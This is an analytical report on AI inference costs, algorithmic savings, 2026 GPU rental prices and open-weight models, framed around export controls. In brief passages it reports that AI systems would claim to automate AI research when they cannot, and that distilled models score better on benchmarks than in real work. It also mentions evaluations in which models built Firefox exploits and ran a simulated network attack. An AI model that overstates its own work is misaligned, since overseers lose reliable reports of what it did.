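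The choice of benchmark can also distort the results. If a test's questions leak into training data, a small model can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure, which makes that ability look cheaper than it is. Zhu found signs of this in six of his ten most important benchmarks. When he removed those six, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated price decline shrank from 40% a year to 29%, and he could no longer be confident that prices had fallen at all.

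### Algorithms, hardware and competition

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much of the price decline came from better algorithms. They began with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can sell access to the same model, so none can charge much more than it costs to run. The price of reaching a given score with these models fell 4.6-fold a year on the science exam and 4.7-fold on the maths one. They divided these figures by the yearly improvement in hardware, using an estimate that the same computing performance gets 30% cheaper each year. This left a little over threefold a year for algorithms. They attributed the difference between the rates of price decline for open-weight models and the whole market to competition.

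| Source of the fall | Science exam | Maths competition |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| All three multiplied | 5.3× | 11.7× |

Only the algorithmic part lets a country do more with the chips it already has. Better hardware helps those who can buy the new chips, so a country that the United States has cut off loses more as chips improve. The 1.4-fold figure may be too low for inference. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power at 8-bit precision grew 2.6-fold.

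Competition cuts sellers' margins but doesn't change the number of chips each task needs. In an earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues add that competition can't keep lowering prices once they reach cost, but technical progress can.

Mistaking a fall in price for an equal fall in computation can lead to large errors. With algorithms cutting the computation needed by a factor of three each year, the government that needed 100 times its spare computing power for facial recognition has to wait 4.2 years. Treating Roodman's 13-fold annual price decline as a saving in computation would give a wait of only 1.8 years.

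The threefold estimate is uncertain. Its 90% intervals run from about 1.5 to 7 on the science exam and from 1.4 to 8 on the maths exam. It also depends on including only the best-value models, since the science data show no algorithmic gain across all open-weight models. The earlier analysis, which used a different benchmark, got results from 3-fold to 12-fold depending on the method. As a check, Gundlach and colleagues cite an energy-use study that found a 3.1-fold gain between 2023 and 2025 after allowing for hardware. If that gain took two years, it was less than twofold a year.

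Du attributes nearly all of the price decline to software and model design, and none to hardware. But he subtracted the factors he could measure and assigned the rest to productivity, so the productivity share also includes any shrinking of sellers' margins.

### How the techniques save computation

The cost of a task is roughly the number of tokens, times the number of parameters the model uses for each token, times the cost of using one parameter. Each of the main techniques reduces at least one of these three factors.

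A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Many of its layers contain separate blocks called experts. A small component called a router sends each token to the few experts it scores highest and combines their outputs. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token, so it does about an eighteenth of the computation of a conventional model of the same size. The real saving in computation is smaller, because a conventional model could probably match its quality with far fewer than 671 billion parameters. The operator also has to keep every expert in memory. At one byte per parameter, that takes at least five H200 chips, which hold 141 billion bytes each.

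Storing a model's parameters at lower precision makes inference cheaper. Engineers divide the parameters into small groups, record a scaling factor for each group and round every parameter to the nearest value that a shorter format allows. A 4-bit format, which allows 16 values, shrinks a model with 70 billion parameters from 140 billion bytes at 16 bits to about 35 billion, so an H200 can read it from memory 137 times a second instead of 34. Rounding too coarsely makes the answers worse, so engineers often keep the most sensitive parts at higher precision. Older chips benefit from the smaller size, but they do the arithmetic faster only if their circuits support the shorter format.

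Caching avoids repeated work. To produce each new token, a model uses intermediate results for every earlier token. Without stored results, it would have to reprocess the whole text each time, so writing 1,000 tokens would mean processing 1 + 2 + 3 + … + 1,000 tokens, or 500,500. With a cache, it processes each token once. Companies also keep the results for text that many requests share, such as a long set of instructions. Gundlach and colleagues found that companies charge about a tenth of the normal price for this text. But the stored results take up a lot of memory. DeepSeek-V3 compresses them with a method called multi-head latent attention, which Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) counts among the model's three main innovations.

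Batching lets many users share each reading of the parameters. With 64 users, an H200 running the 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits can produce up to about 4,400 tokens a second in total, against 69 for a single user. Arithmetic speed becomes the limit only at around 200 users, though long conversations lower these figures. Because replies differ in length, modern systems replace each finished reply with the next request instead of waiting for the whole batch. Batching works best for operators with a lot of traffic, so a small national service may pay more per token than a global one using the same chips.

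Distillation transfers ability from a large model to a smaller one. A developer has the large model answer many questions with its reasoning written out, discards the bad answers and trains the small model to imitate the rest. If the small model uses a tenth as many parameters, each token takes about a tenth of the computation. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work. It also expects that below some size a model can't have strong general abilities, however well its developers distil it.

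Developers can also train models to reason more concisely. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million tokens to solve the same share. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so Epoch AI estimates that the total cost fell about threefold in eight months.

Some of these savings can be made only once. An operator that has gone from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers can't shorten them by another factor of four, and larger batches stop helping once the arithmetic units are fully busy. To sustain a threefold saving every year, researchers have to keep finding new methods.

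### Why the best models cost more to run

Running the best available model has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running whichever model scored highest on a given benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. The price per token generally fell, but the best models were larger and used far more tokens to reason. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes 100 times as much of it, the best result costs ten times as much as before. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles.

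The estimate rests on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, so the exact rate is very uncertain. But the questions stayed the same, so people giving the models longer tasks can't be the explanation.

Higher spending explains much of the progress on some tests. On GPQA Diamond, the scores of the best-value models rose only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of a run constant. Spending made much less difference on mathematics and software tests.

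The philosopher Toby Ord argues that these costs will be a lasting burden, because a company pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI replies that the burden is temporary for any particular ability. On the most optimistic trend, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Both can be right, because users may move on to harder, more expensive jobs as the old ones get cheaper.

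A new model can cost less than the one it beats. R&D World's *Claude Opus 5 outscores Fable 5 on 8 of 13 benchmarks* reports that Opus 5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5, though a model with cheaper tokens can still cost more to use if it needs more of them. High frontier prices may also include high profits. OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 at roughly 30 times the price of GPT-4o, which Du takes as evidence that frontier prices depend more on what customers will pay than on the cost of computation.

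Even so, longer reasoning takes more computation. A country content with last year's abilities needs fewer chips each year to provide them to the same number of people, but one that wants the best answers as soon as they are possible needs more.

### Whether AI will speed up the savings

AI could speed up the search for better algorithms by choosing experiments that let researchers learn more from the chips they use. But testing whether a method works at large scale would still require a lot of chips.

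Suppose AI let researchers run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips. If the pace of research also doubled, a threefold yearly saving would become ninefold. If the pace rose only by a factor of about 1.4 (the square root of two), because good ideas get harder to find, the saving would be about 4.7-fold.

AI can speed up AI research without automating all of it, and OpenAI has already reported that GPT-5.6 helped make itself cheaper to run. Epoch AI was sceptical about full automation. In October 2026 it answered the question "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

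The data so far do not clearly show that prices are falling faster than before. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 post by the software company CatalystNeuro, estimated that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier and that the decline was speeding up. But Zhu's index of token prices did not fall between January and July 2026.

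Faster progress would help countries with few chips only if the new methods reached them. If a company keeps a method secret, its rivals have to either discover it themselves or wait for someone to publish it or release a model that uses it.

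## Market data: whether computing power is becoming abundant

Tokens have become much cheaper, but the chips that produce them became more expensive to rent for most of 2026, until rents began to slip in October or November. Rents are a more direct test of scarcity than token prices because they show what people will pay for an hour of a chip's time, whatever they use it for.

### What it cost to rent a chip in 2026

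Renting an Nvidia H100 cost about $4.70 an hour when the chip was new and soon more than $8, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*. Investors then bought so many to rent out that the price fell to about $2 by 2024. Rents later rose, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, although before late 2025 most observers had expected them to fall again as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. By spring 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

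The most widely quoted prices come from Ornn, which runs a trading platform for computing power and builds its index from completed rentals. In October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, summarising Ornn's data, reported that prices had risen since January by about 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 (a Blackwell chip) and 35% for the H100. The table shows some of the index's hourly prices per chip. The September figures come from 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026), a Korean news report, and the November figures from SpaceX资讯's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (2026), a repost of a story by the Chinese news agency Cailianshe.

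| Chip | September 7 | Late November | Fall from autumn peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.28 | – | – |
| H200 | $4.56 | $6.53 | 16% |
| B200 | $6.75 | $9.07 | 9% |
| B300 | – | $10.87 | 24% |

Even after the autumn fall, an H200 cost 43% more than in early September.

The H100 and H200 do arithmetic at the same speed, but the H200 has more memory and reads it faster. If the H200's rent rose 160% while the H100's rose 35%, it nearly doubled relative to the H100's, which suggests that customers were short of memory for inference more than of raw arithmetic. US export rules give both chips the same total processing performance (TPP).

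Sellers' own prices rose too. On October 1 Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21%. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, calculates that Nebius's H100 rate had risen from $2.95 to $4.50 since May and its B300 rate from $6.10 to $9.50. Nebius said it could already sell all its 2027 capacity on the terms of its latest contracts. The new hourly rates apply to only a small part of its business, so they are better evidence of market conditions than of Nebius's earnings.

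### Why the indices disagree

In mid-October, the hourly price of renting an H100 depended on how it was measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a price of $2.74 for completed rentals from neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. The median of 36 advertised rates from 34 companies was $3.53, and Nebius's list price was $4.50. Advertised rates include offers that nobody accepts, while the index of completed rentals gives more weight to large deals. That index had fallen 1.8% in a week but risen 4.6% in a month.

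The price of computing power depends as much on the length of the contract as on the chip. Fluence, which itself sells computing power, found that a three-year commitment cut the median price by 48%, according to NewsBTC's *Hyperscalers List GPUs at Nearly 2× the GPU-Cloud Price, Fluence Research Finds* (2026). It also found that the biggest cloud companies listed GPUs at nearly twice the price of specialists. If the same discount applied at every provider, one customer could pay nearly four times as much as another for the same chip.

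Indices also differ in how they handle implausible or missing prices. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that collects prices from the web and adds survey data only for the H100. The index rejects implausible jumps, and when a source misses an hour, it reuses that source's last price for a limited time. These rules keep out errors but could make the index slow to register a real crash.

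In late November, many outlets reported that SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia chips, had cut its prices. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) cites several of these stories, but the news came from a single report that SemiAnalysis sent to its clients. The market-wide price falls quoted alongside it came from Ornn. SemiAnalysis and Ornn both sell data on GPU rents. Their figures may well be right, but the articles repeating them add no further evidence.

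### How rents can rise while tokens get cheaper

The chip cost of a token is the rent per hour divided by the number of tokens the chip produces in an hour. Take an H100 that rents for $2.00 an hour in January and $2.70 in October, a rise of 35%. If better software and leaner models raise its output from 1,000 tokens a second to 5,000, the cost of a million tokens falls from 56 cents to 15 cents:

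1.35 ÷ 5 = 0.27, a fall of 73%.

With only a threefold gain in output, the cost would still fall by 55%. Cheap tokens are therefore poor evidence that chips are plentiful.

Moving to a newer chip can have the same effect. The investment blog Temple 8's *The Architecture of the Future* puts a B200's output at about 12,305 tokens a second and an H100's at about 3,000. At Ornn's September rents, a million tokens would cost 15 cents on the B200 and 30 cents on the H100, although the B200 costs twice as much to rent. The B200's advantage varies with the model and the number format, but both costs fall within the 12 to 35 cents per million output tokens that Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* gives for running open-weight models on fully used rented chips.

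Efficiency cannot explain every price cut. Parekh notes that B200 rents rose 48% from late August while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. To cut the cost of a token by 49% at the higher rent, Anthropic would have needed each chip to produce 2.9 times as many tokens after only three months. It may instead have accepted lower margins, sold more of its cheaper models or used chips it had rented earlier at lower prices.

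Parekh interprets rising rents and cheaper tokens as short-term support for the Jevons paradox. The data fit that interpretation, but AI models also improved during those months, which would have raised demand for chips even if token prices had not fallen.

### How fast supply is growing, and what absorbs it

By January 2026 the world had AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The estimate relies on financial reports and analysts' figures. In October Epoch AI estimated that the computing power sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also saw signs of further slowing, but they were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation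 of chips.

If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold every year, chips sold in the latest 12 months account for 60% of all the computing power ever sold. A country cut off from new chips for one year therefore misses out on more than half of the world's total, even if it keeps every chip it already has.

The capacity to run AI agents has grown even faster than computing power, mostly because of newer chips. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit computing power rose 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

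Agents can use a lot of this capacity. An agent that works for eight hours at 50 tokens a second writes 1.44 million tokens, as much as 2,880 chatbot answers of 500 tokens each. It also has to read files, error messages and its own earlier notes. Longer reasoning adds to demand too, by generating more tokens, but on a smaller scale.

No published figure shows what share of the world's chips is running AI agents. But the price of renting any given chip rose for much of a period in which total computing power more than doubled, so demand must have grown faster than supply.

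### What limits supply

Finished chips require processors, high-bandwidth memory and packaging, and the scarcest of these limits output. Each B200 uses eight stacks of memory, so eight million stacks are enough for only a million B200s, no matter how many processors TSMC makes.

Parts shortages also make chips more expensive to replace. Temple 8 argues that because of rising memory prices, a B200 bought for $40,000 in late 2025 would cost more to replace a year later. *Why Blackwell Didn't Ease the H100 Market*, a post on a GPU lender's blog, reports that network switches and power equipment became more expensive too, as did memory. It also says the largest cloud companies had reserved Nvidia's Blackwell output through mid-2026, which sent other buyers back to older chips. The lender profits when old chips hold their value, but the rise in H100 rental prices is consistent with its account.

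Electricity also limits how much computing power is available. The chips that existed in January drew more than 10 gigawatts. In June JPMorgan estimated that companies would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, according to Parekh. If each of the 2027 chips drew a kilowatt, about what a B200 uses, they would need 23 gigawatts before cooling, though many custom chips draw less. Without enough electricity, some of these chips would sit in warehouses while customers still waited for computing power. Unsold servers could therefore mean either that computing power is abundant or that electricity is short.

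Money is the newest constraint. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June analysis of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, whose combined capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point they have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. Technology giants, chip companies and AI cloud firms have already sold or priced more than $300 billion of new stock, according to The Information's *How Much More AI Stock Can the Market Absorb?*

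Smaller companies have a harder time borrowing. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that the neocloud CoreWeave pays 7% on most of its debt because that debt is tied to customers with excellent credit ratings, while buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15% to 16%. A project in Odessa, Texas, shows how financing can become the bottleneck. ChronoScale has a contract worth up to $7.5 billion over six years to run 65 megawatts of chips for an unnamed AI company. *ChronoScale's $7.5B Odessa deal* (Sean, 2026) found that ChronoScale had secured the power by November 19 but not the financing for the chips.

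### Whether high rents reflect scarce credit

Tight lending could keep rents high even if demand were no longer growing, though higher interest rates would themselves add little. Repaying a $40,000 chip over five years costs about $1.11 per hour of use at 7% interest and $1.36 at 15%. The 25-cent difference is a small part of a B200's $9 hourly rent, and would still be small if the server and building doubled the amount borrowed.

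The larger effect comes from projects that never get a loan. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* says most banks know little about AI data centers and rely on a highly rated company to rent the capacity or guarantee the debt. It warns that if lending doesn't change, new projects will stop once the biggest cloud companies can't guarantee any more debt. Owners of existing chips would then face less competition and could charge more.

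The cause of the shortage matters for leverage because credit can recover much faster than anyone can build a memory factory. If tight credit is the main cause, the shortage could end soon after lenders regain confidence. But if memory and packaging are already sold out, easier credit mostly changes who gets the chips. Rental prices alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Both limits probably applied in 2026, with credit becoming more important in the autumn.

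### The case for a coming glut

The clearest warning that computing power may be becoming abundant came from SpaceX, which cut rents on small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers already paid. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX began offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. But SpaceX has particular reasons to cut prices early, since most of its leases are short and it expects many new chips in 2027. The $5 offer is also higher than Ornn's H200 price in early September.

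东方财富网's *SemiAnalysis重磅报告来袭！美国芯片或会过剩 已看到价格降温迹象* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis expects US restrictions on Chinese companies' use of data centers in Southeast Asia to send chips back to the American market, just as Google and Amazon increase output of their own designs. At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply".

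Investors had also begun to worry. On November 24, Nvidia's shares fell nearly 6%, and those of CoreWeave and Nebius fell 11%. These falls are only weak evidence of a glut, because share prices can move for reasons unrelated to the supply of chips. For example, 东方财富网 reports that Nvidia's shares had jumped 30% on the day Jensen Huang returned as chief executive.

The fibre-optic boom around 2000 is the usual precedent. Telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay cable, encouraged by claims that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing almost 13-fold a year. Traffic was actually doubling about once a year. Meanwhile, engineers learned to send many colours of light through one fibre, which multiplied the capacity of cable already in the ground. Prices collapsed, and Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002.

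More efficient inference could help create a glut of chips by letting each one do more work, just as extra colours of light helped create a glut of fibre by letting each strand carry more data. But much of the fibre had never been used, whereas customers were using nearly every available AI chip for most of 2026. Chips also become outdated faster. Unused fibre could still be useful years later, when demand caught up, but a chip bought in 2026 will be slow and power-hungry compared with those sold in 2030. A chip glut could therefore end sooner than the fibre glut did, though it could be just as ruinous for owners.

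Contract prices suggest some easing of the shortage, but not a crash in prices. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some companies were paying more than the current rate to secure chips for later. But 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, citing the data company Silicon Data, reports that by November spot rents for the B200 had risen 28% since May, while prices had risen 22% for one-year contracts and only 14% for two-year contracts. If all three prices had been equal in May, a two-year contract would have cost 11% less than the spot rate in November. Some discount is normal, since the chip will be older by the end of the contract.

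In the latest week of data, which ended November 28, the B200's implied rental price rose 4.7% to $9.52, while the B300's fell 5.7% to $10.85. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that H100 and H200 prices also rose. Chips were somewhat easier to get than in October, but still far from abundant.

### What a glut would look like

In a glut, the prices actually paid to rent both old and new chips would fall for several months. A fall in H100 rents alone could just mean that the chip was getting old. Large blocks of powered capacity would also stand empty, delivery times would shorten, and buyers would start cancelling orders or reselling their places in the queue.

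Comparing orders for new chips with rental prices would help identify the cause. If lenders pull back while demand stays strong, orders fall but rental prices do not. If demand weakens, both fall.

Rents could fall a long way. An H100 and its share of the server and cooling use about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs about 11 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. An owner who has already bought the chip is better off renting it out for 50 cents an hour than switching it off, even if that rent will never repay the loan.

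### Whether a glut would help a country without access

The rental price of an H200 in the United States is a poor measure of US leverage over China. Low US prices do not directly help a country whose companies are not allowed to buy or rent the chips. US controls could even lower prices in the United States while making chips scarcer in China, because computing power that Chinese companies can no longer rent in Malaysia becomes available to American companies.

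A better measure would be the difference in the same chip's price inside and outside the barred country. A glut outside would widen this gap if the controls hold. If smuggling and hidden rentals are easy, prices inside would fall too, and the gap would stay small. A wide gap would also make smuggling more profitable, so a glut would make the controls harder to enforce even if the rules stayed the same. Cloud companies with empty data centers and large debts would have more reason to vet new customers loosely and to lobby for looser rules.

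A glut of computing power would immediately benefit countries that can still rent chips abroad. If Washington delayed a license for a data center in Brazil, a Brazilian hospital could rent cheap computing power in another country, so the license would give Washington less leverage. The United States could still order American cloud companies to cut the hospital off, but that threat works only if the hospital can't rent elsewhere, and in a glut many other companies would be looking for customers.

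## Model comparisons: what freely available models change

The best open-weight models are months behind the best models sold commercially. A country with few chips might have to wait much longer than that to train its own model, and it can avoid that wait by downloading an open-weight one. It still needs chips to run the model, anywhere from one gaming card to many thousands of data-center processors.

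### How far open-weight models trail

The usual way to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which are available only through their makers' services, is to find when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's test score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with a general ability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

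The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on November 4. If each new model arrives two months behind and is replaced three months later, someone who always uses the best open-weight model is three and a half months behind on average. Measuring the lag on release day therefore makes open-weight models look more current than they usually are.

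Other tests mostly find longer lags. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months using an index that combines many benchmarks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields and put it about eight months behind.

In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, that summer and reported the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours,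 it got as far as a model nearly seven months older.

| Source | Test | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General index | Average, early 2026 | 4 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 | 8 |

Estimates of how far open models lag differ partly because they use different test questions. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. The longer lag is probably closer to what users experience, because public questions can leak into training data.

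Kimi K3.1 Pro's ranking depends heavily on the measure. At its launch in October, it scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It came only 13th on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how real users' sessions with AI agents turn out, according to a Chinese technology site (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

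It is not clear that the gap is closing. AISI's cybersecurity estimate fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, but Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months to four.

### Why unreleased models make the gap larger

These comparisons measure the lag from the date a company starts selling a closed model, although it may have had the model for some time by then. If a company finishes a model two months before selling it, an apparent lag of three months is really five.

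Ergo's score matches that of Claude Fable 5, which went on sale in June. Anthropic had already given selected organisations a model of the same class, Mythos Preview, in April. Ergo is six months behind counting from June and seven to eight months behind counting from April. The longer figure still excludes the time Anthropic spent testing Mythos Preview internally.

Chinese companies also keep some models closed. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through Alibaba's service. The gap between open-weight and closed models therefore differs from the gap between China and the United States. It indicates what a third country can download, but not what either government could get from its own companies.

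### Who uses Chinese open-weight models

Open-weight models' share of the tokens sold through OpenRouter rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of November 23, 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) reports that seven of the platform's ten largest open-weight developers are Chinese and that these seven account for 83% of open-weight tokens. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22. A year earlier, only one Chinese model was in the top nine.

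Customers still spend nearly three quarters of their money on closed models, which means that a closed model's token costs on average roughly eight to ten times as much as an open model's. Token counts also give agents a lot of weight because agents resend earlier material at every step. In October the average agent request carried 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a human user's. A model popular for cheap, repetitive agent work can therefore dominate the token count without dominating the market. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the open-model newsletter Interconnects, predicts that open models will spread most in repetitive automation.

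These figures cover only the developers and companies that buy through OpenRouter. According to Yicai Global, they exclude AI companies' own services, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that organisations run on their own machines. They would therefore not include a ministry running a downloaded model on its own servers, which is the case that matters most for chip controls. OpenRouter's customers get their tokens from 131 providers, so they still depend on chips they don't own.

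### What a downloaded model frees its user from

Downloading a model saves the cost of training it. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. One H100 sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of its 16-bit peak, would need 460 years to do that. About 5,500 H100s could do it in a month for $11 million, excluding staff and failed experiments, at October's rental price of $2.74 an hour per chip.

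The user also doesn't need the maker's continuing permission. AISI notes that an organisation can run an open-weight model without sending any data to the maker, and that the maker can't change or withdraw its copy. If a government ordered Moonshot to stop serving a country, the copies already there would keep working. Some models have licences that restrict their use, but a maker may struggle to enforce those terms abroad.

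However, a downloaded model needs chips to run, and it will not improve on its own, so the user still depends on someone publishing the next one.

### How many chips it takes to run one

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, takes up 500 GB. An H200 holds 141 GB, so the weights alone need at least four:

500 ÷ 141 = 3.5, rounded up to 4.

Four H200s hold 564 GB, which leaves 64 GB of working memory for users' conversations.

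Kimi K3.1 Pro is bigger. According to 问舟, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses about 104 billion of them for each token and takes up about 1.4 TB at 4 bits. Ten H200s would just hold it, with almost no memory left for conversations. An operator would more realistically use 16 chips, in two standard servers of eight.

How many more chips it takes depends on how many people use the model and how heavily. The estimates below rest on three assumptions:

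- Each person makes 20 requests a day of 3,500 tokens each, the average size of a human request on OpenRouter.
- A fifth of the day's requests come in the busiest hour.
- Each H200 processes 1,000 tokens a second, counting both reading and writing. That uses about a tenth of its peak arithmetic speed, which leaves a wide margin for delays in memory and in the links between chips.

Each person then needs 3.9 tokens a second in the busiest hour. The rents are based on the late-November price of $6.53 an hour for an H200.

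| | Office of 100 people | A million people |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens a second in the busiest hour | 390 | 3.9 million |
| Chips needed to process them | 0.4 | 3,900 |
| Chips needed to hold the model | 16 | 16 |
| Chips the operator must have | 16 | 3,900 |
| Rent per person per month | $750 | $18 |

The office needs 16 chips only because the model won't fit on fewer, and they would sit idle most of the time. Unless it has secrets to protect, the office would do better to use a smaller model or share a large one with other offices. The number of chips needed to serve a million users depends heavily on the assumed speed. It falls to 1,300 at 3,000 tokens a second per chip and rises to 13,000 at 300.

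Agents need far more computing power. Suppose each person also gives an agent one job a day, consisting of 100 requests of 86,200 tokens each. Even if the operator reuses stored results for 90% of those tokens with almost no computation, each job leaves 862,000 tokens to process. A million such jobs, spread evenly over 24 hours, would take another 10,000 chips. The office's 100 jobs would take about one chip, which it already has to spare.

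### Models on a single consumer machine

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that one high-end gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the lag in everyday use may be longer.

Newer scores on Epoch AI's index suggest a similar lag. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, scored about 145 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147 ten months earlier. Stored at 4 bits each, 35 billion parameters take up 17.5 GB, which fits within the RTX 5090's 32 GB of memory. The comparison is rough, because the 145 has a margin of error of several points and compressing the model to 4 bits could lower its score.

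The best open-weight models are far too big for a single gaming card. Just holding Kimi K3.1 Pro in memory would take 44 RTX 5090s. A gaming card can run a good model from the recent past for one person or a small team, but it cannot replace a data center that serves a country.

Local machines could still take over some of the data center's work. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon et al., 2025) studied the energy efficiency of AI on local hardware, from smartphone processors to Apple's M4 Max, and ways to divide real users' questions between local machines and the cloud. If local machines could answer 80% of the chat requests in the example above, a million users would need 780 data-center chips instead of 3,900. Long agent jobs are harder to move because their text also has to fit in the machine's memory.

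### Whether good models everywhere make chips irrelevant

Some uses need so little computing power that export controls can hardly prevent them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. It built working attacks on six Firefox releases from them, for roughly $1,000 each. That is enough to rent an H200 for about 150 hours, so an attacker would not need a large data center, and refusing to sell chips to the attacker's country would probably not stop the attack.

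The opposing argument is that free models make chips more valuable. If a better model doubles the value of the work a chip can do in an hour, people will pay up to twice as much to rent the chip. Data from 2026 are consistent with this. As open-weight models improved, paid token use on OpenRouter grew 52-fold between January and November, and spending grew 8.4-fold. Rents for Nvidia chips also rose for most of the year. But AI agents were improving and OpenRouter was growing over the same period, so the figures do not show how much of the demand came from free models. Since early October, spending on OpenRouter has grown more slowly than token use.

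Free models also make the number of chips matter more when two countries compete, since both can download the same model. But more chips cannot always make up for a weaker model. In AISI's simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, despite a budget of 100 million tokens.

Good models therefore make chips irrelevant for a small office or a single attacker, but not for a whole country. On the assumptions above, a country with 50 million users would need 195,000 H200s for chat alone and another 500,000 if each user gave an agent one job a day. It could get the model without asking an American company, but to run it at that scale it would still need many US-controlled chips or an adequate substitute. Smaller models would reduce the number of chips needed, and more demanding agent tasks would raise it.

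### Whether open releases would continue without chips

Companies that publish open-weight models need chips too. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more computation used for post-training, which improves a model's performance at particular kinds of work. With fewer chips, Moonshot would probably have released a weaker model or taken longer.

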